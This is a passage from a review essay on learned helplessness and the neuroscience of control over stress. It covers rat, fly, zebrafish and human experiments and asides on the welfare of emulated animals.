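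Unlike empowerment, this measure depends on what the agent does. Someone who always picks yellow will see no difference between the two predictions, even in a world where colour determines every outcome. Similarly, a helpless dog that never jumps would score zero in a shuttlebox where jumping always works. An operator who judged an emulation's control only from recordings of its behaviour could therefore miss control that it has.

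An agent can also cause an event without being able to steer it. In *Infants and Mobiles* (Xu and Triesch, 2026), a simulated infant has to discover which of its limbs moves a mobile. A model based on detecting acts that make the outcome more certain failed when kicking made the mobile's movement more variable. A model that compared outcomes with and without the act succeeded, and it also detected acts that suppress movement. In the variable case, the infant plainly affects the mobile, but whether it controls the mobile is less clear, because it can't choose which movement it will get.

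### Outcomes that matter

Contingency, empowerment and Ligneul's measure all give the same value whether the outcome is relief from pain or a change in the colour of a wall. Salge and colleagues deliberately leave goals out of empowerment so that it applies equally to a bacterium in sugar and a chimpanzee in a group. An emulated mouse with four levers that play four different tones therefore has two bits of empowerment, the same as a mouse whose four levers bring warmth, food, darkness and company. Huys and colleagues object that an agent that could bring about every outcome except the one it cared about would not have much control in any useful sense.

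One remedy is to build the goal into the definition. In *The resource elasticity of control*, Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar (2026) use a measure from Huys and Dayan, the share of the available reward that the agent's acts can secure. When there is a single goal, this is the probability of reaching it with the best available act minus the probability with the worst. For the working wheel, it is 0.85, the same as the contingency. But somebody has to specify the goal. For an emulation, that would probably be the operator, who might get it wrong.

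Solomyak and colleagues also show that control can depend on an agent's resources. In their treasure hunt, players chose a vehicle and bought up to three tickets to improve their chance of boarding it. In both of the versions they compare, three tickets for the right vehicle always lead to the treasure and three for the wrong one never do, so the reward-based measure gives full control. In the first version a single ticket is enough, while in the second one ticket is useless and two work half the time. A measure based on information, which here weights all of a player's options equally, gives 0.9 bits for the first version and 0.39 for the second. The 514 players noticed such differences, and bought more extra tickets where these improved their chances. Similarly, a mouse might have to press a lever a thousand times to turn off a heat lamp, in which case it has control over the lamp only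 if it can manage that many presses.

### Choice, challenge and agency

Animal welfare scientists usually include what the animal wants in their definition of control. Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, define control as the ability to predictably produce desired results. Choice is selecting from more than one alternative. They regard choice as a main way of exercising control, which is probably why people so often treat the two as the same. A challenge is an opportunity to reach a goal that takes some skill and attention.

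Agency is broader and harder to define. *The agency domain and behavioral interactions* (Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb, 2023) defines it as the capacity for voluntary, self-generated and goal-directed behaviour that the animal is motivated to perform. Englund and Cronin follow the animal behaviour researchers Marek Špinka and Françoise Wemelsfelder, who define agency as engaging successfully with the environment beyond what immediate needs require, for example by gaining skills or information. A hungry mouse that walks to its food bowl shows agency under the first definition, but not obviously under the second.

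Špinka later made room for both by dividing agency into four tiers, which Littlewood and colleagues adopt:

- Passive or reactive agency consists of reflexes, such as a moon jellyfish diving when the water becomes turbulent.
- Action-driven agency serves survival, as when an animal looks for food or shelter or flees a predator.
- Competence-building agency produces skills and knowledge for later use. Exploration and some play belong here, and so does working for food when the same food is available for free.
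- Aspirational agency involves long-term plans and goals, for which there is little evidence in animals other than humans.

Littlewood and colleagues aim their welfare assessments at the competence-building tier. A virtual environment could provide control and still fall short of that tier. An emulated mouse with reliable levers for heat, light and food would have a good deal of control over things that matter to it, but once it had mastered the levers, it might have nothing left to learn. Englund and Cronin argue that agency needs both control and challenges that the animal can overcome. Without control, an animal has little reason to take on a challenge, and a challenge far beyond its abilities is likely to cause frustration or anxiety.

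### Hard cases

A mouse that can reach its food through either of two identical doors has a choice. Animals of several species prefer two options to one even when the reward is equal. But which door the mouse picks doesn't affect the food. The mouse does control whether it eats, since it could stay where it is, but it would have the same control with one door. An operator could add more doors without increasing that control.

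Now suppose that a tone always sounds ten seconds before a shock that nothing can stop. The shock is predictable, but its contingency on the mouse's behavior is zero. The warning may still be useful. If bracing makes the shock hurt less, the mouse has some control over its pain, though none over the current. In the rat experiments, by contrast, shocks began at unpredictable times, but rats with a working wheel could end them. A rat that ends its own shock can also tell when it is about to end, while its yoked partner can't. Some of the benefit that researchers credit to control in the triadic design could therefore come from predictability.

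A switch that always works a lamp has a contingency of 1. If the mouse does not care about the lamp, the switch gives it no control under Englund and Cronin's definition, which requires a desired result. The mouse does have control under the broader definition, the ability to change an outcome's probability, but an operator could claim little credit for providing it. Still, an observer cannot easily be sure that an outcome does not matter to an animal. Xu and Triesch cite experiments in which infants of two or three months kicked more when their kicks moved a mobile, although the movement brought them no food or pain relief. A mouse might likewise become interested in a lamp because it can work it.

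An animal can exercise control by doing nothing. Maier's dogs that ended shocks by keeping still had as much control as dogs that pressed a panel. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about a dog that ignores a toy, and about training in which a dog rests its chin on a support to accept a procedure and can withdraw consent at any time. A dog that keeps still because stillness works may look just like one that has given up. We can tell whether it has control by finding out what would happen if it moved. But control does not guarantee agency. If a lamp stays off whenever an emulated mouse lies still, a sleeping mouse keeps it off without trying to.

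## The neural reinterpretation: control is learned, passivity is not

In 2016, about fifty years after the dog experiments, Maier and Seligman reviewed what neuroscientists had since found about learned helplessness and concluded that their theory was backwards. They now argued that prolonged shock makes an animal passive and fearful without any learning, but that the animal can learn it has control, which suppresses the reaction.

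In the dog experiments, the escape group did about as well as the untreated group, and only the yoked dogs failed. We would see this pattern if the harm came from being unable to stop the shocks, but also if all shock did harm and control cancelled it. Behaviour alone could not distinguish between these explanations, so researchers had to look inside the brain of an animal that has control.

Maier's laboratory at the University of Colorado did most of this work. According to Baratta and colleagues, the team first looked for something that uncontrollable shock switches on. By 2005, its results suggested instead that the brain detects control. Maier told NIMH, the US National Institute of Mental Health, that when an animal can cope, the cortex detects this and "then sends inhibitory signals to the brainstem".

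### The wheel-turn experiment

*Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress* (Amat, Paul and colleagues, 2006) describes the rat version of the triadic design. A rat sits in a small plastic box with a wheel at the front. Its tail sticks out at the back, where the experimenters tape it to a rod and attach electrodes. The rat then receives 100 shocks, about a minute apart, which get stronger over the session.

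At first, a quarter turn of the wheel ends the shock. As the rat gets faster, it has to turn the wheel further, up to four full turns, so a chance nudge won't end the shock. If the rat does not complete the required turn within 30 seconds, the shock stops anyway and the requirement drops back to a quarter turn. The yoked rat sits in a similar box with a fixed wheel, and its shocks start and stop with the first rat's. A third rat gets no shocks.

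A day later, all three go into a shuttlebox, where they must cross to the other side and back to end a shock. Yoked rats often sit through the full 30 seconds. Rats that had a working wheel do about as well as rats that were never shocked. In a gentler test, researchers put a young rat into an adult's cage and time how long the adult spends sniffing and grooming it. Yoked adults spend much less time doing this.

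Baratta and colleagues use shock because a machine can start and stop it for two animals at the same instant. Nobody has found a way to do this with a stressor such as a beating from a larger rat, because one animal would have to be able to end the beating while its partner suffered an identical one.

### From shock to passivity

The dorsal raphe nucleus is a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the rat's brainstem, roughly a third of which release serotonin. Maier's team suspected that these serotonin cells produce helplessness because their fibres reach regions that govern fear and escape. In the amygdala, serotonin from the raphe increases fear. In the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that organises flight, it suppresses escape. Overactivity in this one source could therefore make a rat both passive and easily frightened, a combination the 1976 theory had not explained.

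Experiments confirmed the suspicion. Inescapable shock raises serotonin in the raphe for the whole session, while equal escapable shock causes only a brief rise at the start. Destroying the raphe or quieting its serotonin cells during the shocks prevents the later passivity and fear. When researchers used a drug to activate these cells in rats that received no tailshock, the rats later behaved as if they had been through inescapable shock. This is very hard to reconcile with the original theory, because those rats had no shocks from which to learn that nothing they did would help.

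The raphe responds less in a rat with a working wheel either because uncontrollable shock excites it more, or because both kinds of shock excite it equally and control then inhibits it. In *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit*, Dolzani, Baratta and colleagues (2016) examined the lateral habenula, a small structure near the middle of the brain that is one of the raphe's main sources of excitation. They gave habenula neurons a light-sensitive protein that stops them firing under green light, and switched the light on only during each inescapable shock.

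Each group had ten or eleven rats. In rats without the protein, inescapable shock cut the time spent investigating a young rat by about 45 percentage points, measured against each animal's own baseline. In rats with a silenced habenula, the drop was about 6 points, which could easily be chance. In another experiment, with seven or eight rats per group, silencing also prevented the rise in serotonin in the amygdala, both during the shocks and during the test the next day, when the light was off.

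The habenula has to be active for inescapable shock to cause harm, but it is just as active when the rat has control. Dolzani and colleagues measured what share of the habenula cells that send fibres to the raphe had recently been active. In the part of the habenula that responded most, the share was about 15 percentage points higher after escapable shock than in unshocked rats, and about 12 points higher after inescapable shock. Allowing for sampling error, the share after inescapable shock could have exceeded the share after escapable shock by at most 4 points. Baratta and colleagues report that the other known sources of excitation are also just as active when the rat has control, so the brake is the remaining candidate for what control changes.

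### Detecting control

The raphe probably can't detect whether turning a wheel stops a shock, because it is small and lacks the necessary signals about touch and movement. Some other part of the brain has to compare what happens when the rat turns the wheel with what happens when it does not.

Psychologists already knew of a system that does this from experiments in which rats work for food. A rat can learn to press a lever in two ways. The goal-directed system tracks whether the press causes the food. If food starts to arrive without a press, or the rat no longer wants it, the rat presses less. The habit system ties the press to the sight of the lever and does not track the result, so a rat acting from habit keeps pressing for food it does not want. The advantage of habit is that it needs little attention. New tasks usually begin under the goal-directed system and pass to the habit system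 with practice.

The goal-directed system links the prelimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, to the dorsomedial striatum and a region of the thalamus. The habit system uses the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum and the cortex that handles sensation and movement. Either system can get a rat to turn a wheel, but only the goal-directed system detects that turning the wheel ended the shock.

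The brake also starts in the prelimbic cortex, where some neurons send long fibres down to the raphe. These neurons mostly excite local neurons that inhibit the serotonin cells, so the net effect is to reduce serotonin. To see whether control engages this pathway, Baratta's team injected the raphe with a dye that travels back along the fibres and marks the cortical cells they come from. After escapable shock, many of the marked cells contained Fos, a protein that neurons make when they have been active, but far fewer did after inescapable shock.

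The timing fits, since rats master the wheel within 15 to 20 shocks, and Christianson, Flyer-Adams and colleagues (2014) note in *Learned stressor resistance requires extracellular signal-regulated kinase in the prefrontal cortex* that inhibition of the raphe first becomes detectable at about that point. This would explain why serotonin rises briefly at the start in rats with control, as they have not yet learned that they have it.

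The evidence is weakest for the link between detection and braking. The prelimbic neurons that project to the striatum are different cells from those that project to the raphe, although the two kinds are mixed in one layer. Baratta and colleagues suggest that the thalamus relays the signal from the first group to the second, because its fibres contact many cells in that layer. When they artificially activated the thalamus, the cells that project to the raphe became active. So the connection exists, but nobody has yet shown that it carries information about control.

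### Silencing and activating the prefrontal cortex

Brain activity that accompanies control is not necessarily what protects the rat. In *Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior and dorsal raphe nucleus* (2005), Amat, Baratta and colleagues tested this by injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for a few hours, into the medial prefrontal cortex before the shocks. The rats learned to turn the wheel to end the shocks as well as undrugged rats did, but serotonin still surged in the raphe, and they later froze and failed to escape just like yoked rats. Muscimol made no difference to yoked rats or to rats that received no shocks.

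The 1976 theory would have partly predicted this. A defender could argue that a rat with a silenced prefrontal cortex cannot tell that the wheel works, and so learns that it is helpless. But if helplessness came from learning that acts and outcomes are unrelated, and this cortex is needed to compare them, then silencing it should have prevented passivity in the yoked rats, which it did not. The defender would have to say that rats use this region to learn that they have control and another region to learn that they lack it.

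The result also answers Russell Church's objection that the shocks are matched to the sensitivity of the animal with control but not to that of its yoked partner. The rats with a silenced cortex still ended their own shocks, so the shocks were still matched to their sensitivity, but the rats no longer benefited from control.

In 2008, Amat's team ran the opposite experiment. They used picrotoxin, a drug that makes neurons more active by blocking inhibition, to stimulate the same cortex in yoked rats during the shocks. These rats' wheels had no effect on the shocks, but their raphe responded weakly and they later escaped well. An operator could presumably protect an emulation in a similar way without giving it control, whether or not that would be a decent way to treat it.

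Amat's team then studied the two learning systems. Baratta and colleagues report that escapable shock activated the dorsomedial striatum but not the dorsolateral striatum, the habit region. The experimenters next blocked NMDA receptors, which neurons need for many kinds of learning, in one region or the other while the rats had a working wheel. When the receptors were blocked in the dorsomedial striatum, the rats lost their protection, and the raphe responded as if they had no control. Blocking them in the dorsolateral striatum had no effect. Both groups of rats kept turning the wheel.

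Together, these experiments mean that a rat can have control, and use it a hundred times in a row, without benefiting from it. The rat benefits only if its goal-directed system produces the response. Nearly all the rats were male, and this kind of control has turned out not to protect females.

### How control protects against later stress

On the old theory, immunization worked because a dog that had learned to expect control was slow to stop expecting it. Amat, Paul and colleagues looked for the physical trace of that learning.

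Some of their rats had a session with the wheel on the first day. A week later they received 100 inescapable shocks in a different apparatus, a plastic tube, and the next day they went into the shuttlebox. These rats escaped about as well as rats that had never been shocked. Rats whose first session had also been inescapable did badly, like rats that had spent the first day in their cages. In a parallel experiment with seven or eight rats per group, the team measured serotonin in the raphe during the inescapable shocks. In rats with earlier control, it rose only about as much as it normally does during escapable shock.

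The team then injected muscimol or anisomycin into the medial prefrontal cortex at various points, with about eight rats in each group. Anisomycin stops cells from making new proteins and so interferes with forming lasting memories.

| Drug | When the rats received it | Did earlier control still protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Muscimol | Before the session with control | No |
| Muscimol | Straight after that session | Yes |
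| Muscimol | Before the inescapable shocks a week later | No |
| Muscimol | Before the shuttlebox test | Yes |
| Anisomycin | Before the session with control | No |
| Anisomycin | Straight after that session | In part |
| Anisomycin | Before the inescapable shocks a week later | Yes |

For earlier control to protect a rat, its prefrontal cortex has to be working both while the rat has control and later when it does not, but the cortex has to make new proteins only around the first session. This is what one would expect if the prefrontal cortex stores something during the first session and uses it in the second. Amat and colleagues also tested whether rats simply fail to recall under a drug what they learned without it, or the reverse. They gave one group muscimol in both sessions, and the protection still disappeared. In eight rats that received muscimol two millimetres further forward or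 back, earlier control protected as usual. Anisomycin has side effects besides blocking protein production, which is a reason for some caution. But if it had merely silenced neurons, it would have removed the protection when given in either session, as muscimol did, and it did so only when given around the first.

The cortex seems to store a change in its pathway to the raphe. This pathway is normally inactive during inescapable shock, but Baratta and colleagues found that it became active if the rat had been given a working wheel a week earlier. Amat and colleagues liken this to an "illusion of control".

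Christianson and colleagues blocked NMDA receptors in the prelimbic cortex of nine rats before the session with control. These rats got no protection from the session, while eight rats given salt water did. A second experiment blocked ERK, an enzyme that helps turn a burst of activity into lasting change in a neuron. This removed the protection in thirteen rats that received the drug in the prelimbic cortex, but not in six that received it in the adjacent infralimbic cortex. In the first experiment, however, blocking NMDA receptors in the infralimbic cortex removed the benefit in the test with the young rat, though not in the shuttlebox. Some of the drug may have leaked from one area to the other.

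Prefrontal neurons behave differently after a rat has had control over shocks. Varela, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Control over stress, but not stress per se increases prefrontal cortical pyramidal neuron excitability*, recorded electrical pulses averaging 103 millivolts in cells from rats with a working wheel, against 95 in unshocked rats and 93 in yoked rats. The charge that lingers after each pulse, which makes another pulse more likely, was nearly twice as large in cells from rats with control as in cells from unshocked rats. However, the smallest current needed to make a cell fire was no lower, so the cells had become more excitable only in some respects.

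Immunization can last from adolescence into adulthood. Baratta and colleagues describe rats that had one session with the wheel at 35 days old. Inescapable shock 56 days later did not have its usual effects. Immunization can also protect against a different kind of stressor. A session with the wheel protected rats against the effects of a social defeat a week later, although the two events took place on different floors and with different experimenters.

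Amat's team found that stimulating the cortex during inescapable shock protected rats against later inescapable shock, but stimulating it without shock did not. Apparently the lasting change, which may lie in the pathway from cortex to raphe, occurs only when the cortex is active while a stressor is exciting other parts of the brain. Nobody knows yet what the stressor contributes.

An emulation whose synapses never change, like those of the virtual fly, therefore could not be immunized. It might still benefit from control while a stressor lasts, because anisomycin left that immediate benefit intact in rats. If rats are a guide, an emulation that could learn but had never met anything unpleasant would not have gained resistance from controlling pleasant things.

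### Why helplessness fades in days

The original theory could not explain why dogs that had learned they were helpless recovered within two days. In the new account, the recovery is due to a receptor.

Serotonin cells in the raphe have receptors for their own serotonin. When the level around them rises, these receptors slow the cells down. A long session of inescapable shock makes the receptors less sensitive, so the cells then overreact to minor events. Five minutes with a young rat would not normally trouble an adult, but after inescapable shock it releases large amounts of serotonin in the amygdala and elsewhere. On this view, a yoked rat fails in the shuttlebox because the test itself sets off an oversized response. In support of this, quieting the raphe just before the test restores normal behaviour.

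Maier's laboratory tested the idea on slices of raphe tissue. A day after inescapable shock, the cells needed a higher concentration of serotonin to slow their firing than cells from unshocked rats or from rats that could control the shock. A week after the shock, sensitivity was back to normal. The rats' helplessness lasts roughly as long as the receptors are less sensitive, so they can recover without forgetting anything.

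This does not account for Maier and Seligman's cage-raised rats, which still failed to escape after a week, when the receptors should have recovered.

### Is passivity the default?

It is now hard to dispute that control actively protects against harm from shock, at least in male rats and for harms that depend on the raphe, which are far from the only ones shock causes. Silencing a piece of cortex removes the protection, and stimulating the same piece provides it. Most of the evidence comes from a single laboratory and its former members, so more replication by others would be welcome.

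Some researchers doubt that control is what matters. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype Between Stress-Enhanced Fear Learning and Learned Helplessness* cites evidence that helplessness may come from the unpredictability of the shocks, which a working wheel also reduces. Silencing the cortex doesn't settle this, because it might also stop a rat from using predictability. The results from the striatum favour control, since the region that mattered is the one that relates actions to their outcomes.

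Maier and Seligman proposed in 2016 that passivity is the default, or unlearned, reaction to prolonged aversive events. It is not how animals normally behave. Untreated dogs yelped and ran about when the current came on, and even the dogs from the harness did so at first. Fish also struggle before they go still.

The rat experiments do not show that animals expect by default to have no control over their surroundings. A surge of serotonin suppresses escape, but it is not an expectation, and a rat with a quiet raphe will readily try things out. *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review for people who plan such housing, drops this qualification and reports strong evidence that both humans and animals have such a default expectation.

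The experiments show that a rat can become passive without learning that it lacks control, but they don't show that animals never learn this. The question was still open enough in 2021 to prompt a commentary called *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, and other authors still treat a sense of helplessness as something that experience builds up. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, for example, proposes that people and animals use many particular experiences to form a general belief about how much control they have, and carry that belief into new situations. Experience could weaken such a belief as well as strengthen it.

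It would certainly help explain the human evidence. Hiroto and Seligman's students did worse at stopping a noise after a few insoluble puzzles. It seems far-fetched to attribute that to the same reaction that 100 electric shocks produce in a rat, and in an earlier experiment most students explained their passivity by saying that they had no control. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* identifies an area called BA 32 as the likely human counterpart of the rat's prelimbic cortex, so people may have the brake as well, but they may also draw conclusions about whether they have control.

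Pigeons that were given food regardless of what they did were slower to learn later, although nothing aversive had happened to them. The raphe account doesn't obviously explain this. If the result is sound, people are not the only animals that can learn that their acts are useless, even though such learning is not what makes a shocked rat passive. A comfortable virtual world would have no prolonged stressor to excite an emulated raphe, so an operator would have to worry about the learned kind of helplessness.

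## Exceptions and counter-evidence to the neural account

Being able to stop a shock by turning a wheel protects a male rat from the passivity and fear that follow inescapable shock, but not from all of the shock's effects. Baratta and colleagues list several harms that are just as large when the rat has control. After escapable or inescapable shock, rats lose some of their preference for sugar water and run less each day in an exercise wheel. Their stress hormones rise as high and take as long to fall. The autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heart rate, reacts just as strongly, and many immune responses are the same.

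Researchers often take a weaker preference for sugar as a sign that an animal enjoys things less. If they are right, a rat that can still escape may have lost some of its capacity for pleasure. Letting an emulated rat switch off a painful stimulus would not by itself make the stimulus harmless.

Baratta and colleagues conclude that control works through particular circuits rather than simply making shock less unpleasant, so it should help only with behaviour that those circuits govern. Studies of fear test this prediction. The infralimbic cortex, next to the prelimbic, restrains fear through the amygdala. Rats that have had control over shock freeze less at a signal for it and get over that fear sooner, unless the experimenters silence the infralimbic cortex. Freezing at the smell of a predator does not depend on the amygdala, and control does not reduce it. The explanation is less secure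 for changes in sugar preference and running, because it also needs evidence about which circuits produce them.

Control can also do more than cancel harm. In one experiment, rats on a cold cage floor competed for a single warm spot. Rats that had been able to stop shocks by turning a wheel a week earlier held the spot longer than rats that had never been shocked, while yoked rats held it about as long as the unshocked ones. Inescapable shock did no damage on this test, so the rats with control must have gained something extra. Inhibiting the prelimbic cortex during the shocks removed their advantage.

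### Why control fails to protect female rats

When the Colorado laboratory finally tested female rats, they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did. Afterwards, though, they were as fearful, as avoidant of other rats and as bad at escaping as their yoked partners. Their serotonin response in the raphe also resembled that of rats without control, and a session with the wheel did not immunize them against later shock.

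The 1976 theory cannot easily explain why control failed to protect females, because they had control and used it efficiently. The newer account can, because under it control helps only when the goal-directed system produces the response. In females, turning the wheel mainly activated the habit region of the striatum, rather than the goal-directed region as in males. When the experimenters inactivated the habit system, control protected females too.

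Dopamine may explain why the sexes differ. During escapable shock, dopamine in the prelimbic cortex rose only briefly in males, but in females it stayed high throughout the session and afterwards. Too much dopamine acting on D1 dopamine receptors can impair the prefrontal cortex and strengthen habits. The team therefore injected a D1 blocker into females' prelimbic cortex before the session. Activity shifted towards the goal-directed region, and the females now benefited from control.

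The team proposed this explanation after an unexpected result, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but it led to two further experiments that could have contradicted it, and both supported it. The explanation also suggests that the task may be partly to blame. Female rats form habits faster than males when they work for sugar on a schedule that makes rewards available only after varying intervals. The wheel task resembles such a schedule because working faster does not bring more relief. Baratta and colleagues propose testing tasks in which the amount of effort matters more, since such tasks might protect females without any drug.

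Studies without a proper comparison group can confuse this question. *mPFC Synaptosome Proteomics Reveals Novel Pathways and Muscarinic Receptor Changes* (Abdulla, Garcia-Milian and colleagues, 2026) found that inescapable shock significantly slowed later escape in female mice but not in males. Each group had only four mice of each sex. The mice labelled "escapable" had received no shocks before the escape test, so the experiment compared earlier shock with no earlier shock and cannot show whether control protects either sex.

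### Stress hormones do not track protection

Levy, Frank and colleagues (2026) show in *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns* why a blood sample would be a misleading measure of the benefit of control. They ran the standard wheel experiment with eight rats of each sex in each group and measured corticosterone, the rat's counterpart of the human stress hormone cortisol. They took blood before the 100 shocks, immediately afterwards and four hours later. The table gives the levels immediately after the session, in micrograms per decilitre, and compares them with the behavioural results of earlier experiments.

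| Sex | Unshocked | Shock with control | Shock without control | Does control prevent later passivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1.2 | 42.3 | 41.2 | Yes |
| Female | 3.7 | 49.1 | 64.5 | No |

Control protects males but not females, yet it changed the hormone level only in females, lowering it by about a quarter. This difference was still present after four hours.

Hormone levels in the brain fit the behaviour better. In a separate experiment with five to eight females per group, Levy and colleagues washed the blood out of the brain and measured the hormone in the prefrontal cortex, both parts of the striatum and a midbrain region. Shock raised the hormone in every region, and control made no difference. In males, the same laboratory had found the reverse of the blood results, with control lowering the hormone in the prefrontal cortex. However, the team sampled the females' brains only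 immediately after the shocks, so a difference could have appeared later.

Levy and colleagues speculate that falling back on habit may itself reduce the hormone in the blood, since a routine is predictable and takes little effort, but there is little evidence for this yet. They also did not track the females' hormonal cycles, which can strongly affect stress hormones.

A week later, all the rats from the blood experiment received 100 inescapable shocks in a different apparatus. Hormone levels reached 39.9 micrograms in males whose first shocks had been inescapable, compared with 30.7 in males that had had control and 28.3 in males new to shock. Earlier control therefore affected the males' hormone response to the later shocks, although it had not affected their response to the first ones. The team found no significant effect in females and describes the benefit as confined to males. But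 the gap between females with and without earlier control was about 12 micrograms, compared with about 9 in males. The female measurements varied much more, and a direct test showed no sex difference in the pattern. It is therefore unclear whether females also benefit.

### Helpless flies

Fruit flies have no prefrontal cortex, but they too can become passive when they cannot stop something unpleasant. In 2013, Yang, Bertolucci and colleagues exposed flies to pulses of heat. *Drosophila melanogaster as a neurobehavioral model for sex differences in stress response* reports that flies of both sexes became less active if they could not stop the heat than if they could stop it by moving, and that the effect was larger in females.

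Batsching, Wolf and Heisenberg (2016), in *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, repeated this with electric shock. They put each fly in a dark chamber about three centimetres long. If a "master" fly rested for more than a second, it got a mild shock that stopped as soon as it walked. A yoked fly in another chamber got the same shocks whatever it was doing. After 20 minutes, the shocks stopped and the researchers watched the flies for ten minutes. The 220 yoked flies walked less and more slowly than their masters and took fewer but longer rests. The masters did not differ from 174 flies that had received no shocks.

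The yoked flies seem to have noticed that walking did not help. When a shock came while both flies were at rest, the yoked fly took longer to start walking. Yoked flies also took twice as long to leave the chamber for the light, and at first failed to learn which side of the chamber was safe. They recovered with practice. When the experimenters gave yoked flies control for a further 20 minutes, the flies at first behaved like those still yoked, but gradually caught up with flies that had control throughout.

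Master flies got shocks only while resting, but yoked flies also got them while walking, so the shocks may have punished walking directly. Batsching and colleagues consider this very unlikely, partly because heat and electric shock, which flies sense in different ways, had such similar effects. But the heat experiment had the same design flaw, so the similarity doesn't rule out this explanation. A better design would punish the yoked flies equally often for resting and for walking.

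The flies' passivity also depended closely on where it began. Flies stayed passive after handling if they were returned to a shock chamber, but not if they were put in a heat chamber of similar size. In an open arena, masters and yoked flies walked equally little, and less than unshocked flies, so the shocks reduced walking whether or not the flies could control them. Males courted normally after shocks they could not control. In contrast, Overmier and Seligman's dogs were still passive when they were moved from a harness to a shuttlebox a day later. Twenty minutes of mild shocks may have been too little to make flies passive across settings.

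Serotonin contributes to the flies' response, as it does in rats, but not in the same way. Sitaraman, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Serotonin Systems Mediate Memory Enhancement and Escape Latencies*, studied flies after unpredicted bursts of heat. The flies were slower to escape, but when they could then control the temperature by choosing where to stand, they remembered the place better than usual. Separate serotonin circuits were involved in the two effects, so a slow escape doesn't have to mean poor learning.

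### Fish that stop swimming

Experiments on larval zebrafish pose the most direct challenge to the idea that passivity is unlearned. A larva tries to hold its position in a current, so if the scene beneath it drifts forward, it swims to keep up. Researchers can hold the fish in place, detect its attempts to swim and move a projected scene as if those attempts had worked. They can also make the scene move independently of the fish's attempts.

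In a 2019 study by Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues at Janelia Research Campus, fish whose swimming had no effect on the scene for tens of seconds gave up for a similar length of time. The Simons Foundation's *Frustrated Fish Reveal Glia's Computational Role in Motivated Behavior* (2019) reports that they then tried again. The experiment involved no shock or other obvious source of pain.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out more of the mechanism. They alternated between a closed loop, in which swimming moved the scene, and an open loop, in which it did not. The sequence they propose is roughly this:

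1. Failed attempts to swim activate neurons in the hindbrain that release noradrenaline.
2. The noradrenaline quickly makes the fish swim harder, often in a struggle.
3. It also raises calcium in radial astrocytes, which are glia, cells of the brain that are not neurons. Mu's team had found that this calcium builds up as failures accumulate.
4. The astrocytes release ATP, a molecule that enzymes outside the cells convert into adenosine.
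5. Adenosine excites a group of neurons that suppress swimming.

Drugs could affect struggling and passivity separately. When Chen and colleagues blocked the receptors through which noradrenaline acts on the astrocytes, the fish struggled as usual but spent less time passive. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, had a similar effect. Blocking a different kind of noradrenaline receptor weakened the struggling. Fish given extra ATP during inescapable exposure to ultraviolet light gave up sooner. In Mu's experiments, according to Janelia Research Campus, fish with overactive astrocytes spent more than half their time passive.

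Passivity in the fish looks much more like what the 1976 theory describes than what Maier and Seligman later proposed. In their later view, prolonged shock makes a rat passive whether or not it detects that it lacks control. The fish, however, becomes passive because its attempts fail, and part of its brain keeps something like a running count of the failures. Its noradrenaline neurons respond specifically to failed attempts, which suggests that they compare what the fish does with what happens next.

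Whether the fish "learns" that it lacks control depends on the definition of learning. It gathers evidence and changes its behaviour, but tries again within a minute or so. These experiments do not show that it expects to fail in other places or on other days, as the original theory required. Giving up for a while may be sensible, because it saves energy and conditions may have changed by the next attempt. The experiments show that animals can detect a lack of control and respond with passivity, but not that this detection causes the lasting passivity of a shocked dog.

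The comparison also lacks the yoked control of the triadic design. In the open loop, the fish loses control, but it also sees different things, because the scene no longer moves backwards when it swims. A yoked fish would have to watch a recording of another fish's successful swim. The circuit also responds to more than futility. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* reports that low oxygen affects the same noradrenaline neurons and glia, and that stimulating the neurons changes swimming and breathing much as low oxygen does. The system may more broadly limit effort that the fish cannot sustain.

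Zebrafish also respond to inescapable shock, but the results only partly support the rat account. *Neuromodulation and Behavioral Flexibility in Larval Zebrafish* describes experiments by Andalman and colleagues in which young fish became passive as activity rose in part of the habenula, a region that is also necessary for inescapable shock to affect rats. But overall activity in the raphe fell, and inhibiting its serotonin neurons made the fish swim more slowly. In rats, by contrast, too much serotonin from the raphe produces passivity. Evolution has apparently kept some of the same brain regions but changed how they are connected, or different serotonin neurons may do different things.

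### What happens in people

Some human experiments are consistent with the rat work. *The Modulatory Effect of Control on Stress Responding* (Meine, 2021), a dissertation, reports two studies that adapted the animal design for people. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, differed depending on whether people could control the stress, and was related to how helpless they felt. *Perceived control as a resilience factor* (Meier, Kollmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and other work. When people could control mild shocks and noise, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active and the insula, a region involved in pain and stress, was less active. People with phobias showed a similar prefrontal pattern, and less activity in the amygdala, when they could control videos of what they feared.

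But other studies found the prefrontal region more active in people who could not end the stressor. Evidence for immunization is also mixed. In one experiment, people escaped more efficiently after controllable than after uncontrollable stress. In another, control over electric shocks did not affect people's later performance on a memory task, although their own ratings of their control did predict their performance. A small pilot study found only marginal signs that control over physical stress changed how the brain handled social stress.

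Meier and colleagues then tested 116 young men on two separate days. On the first day, inside a brain scanner, the men did arithmetic and rotated shapes in their heads while a panel of supposed experts watched and criticised them. On the second, they went through 45 trials of noise bursts and unpleasant shocks to the hand. The researchers told them that pressing the right key quickly enough would stop the noise and shocks, but the length of every trial was fixed in advance.

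A statistical model sorted the men into two groups by how much control they reported during the second task. The 68 men in one group averaged 1.3 on a seven-point scale, and the 48 in the other averaged 3.5. The men who felt more control also felt less helpless and rated the shocks as less unpleasant, although their shocks were no weaker. They reported fewer bodily symptoms over the previous weeks, but no less anxiety or depression.

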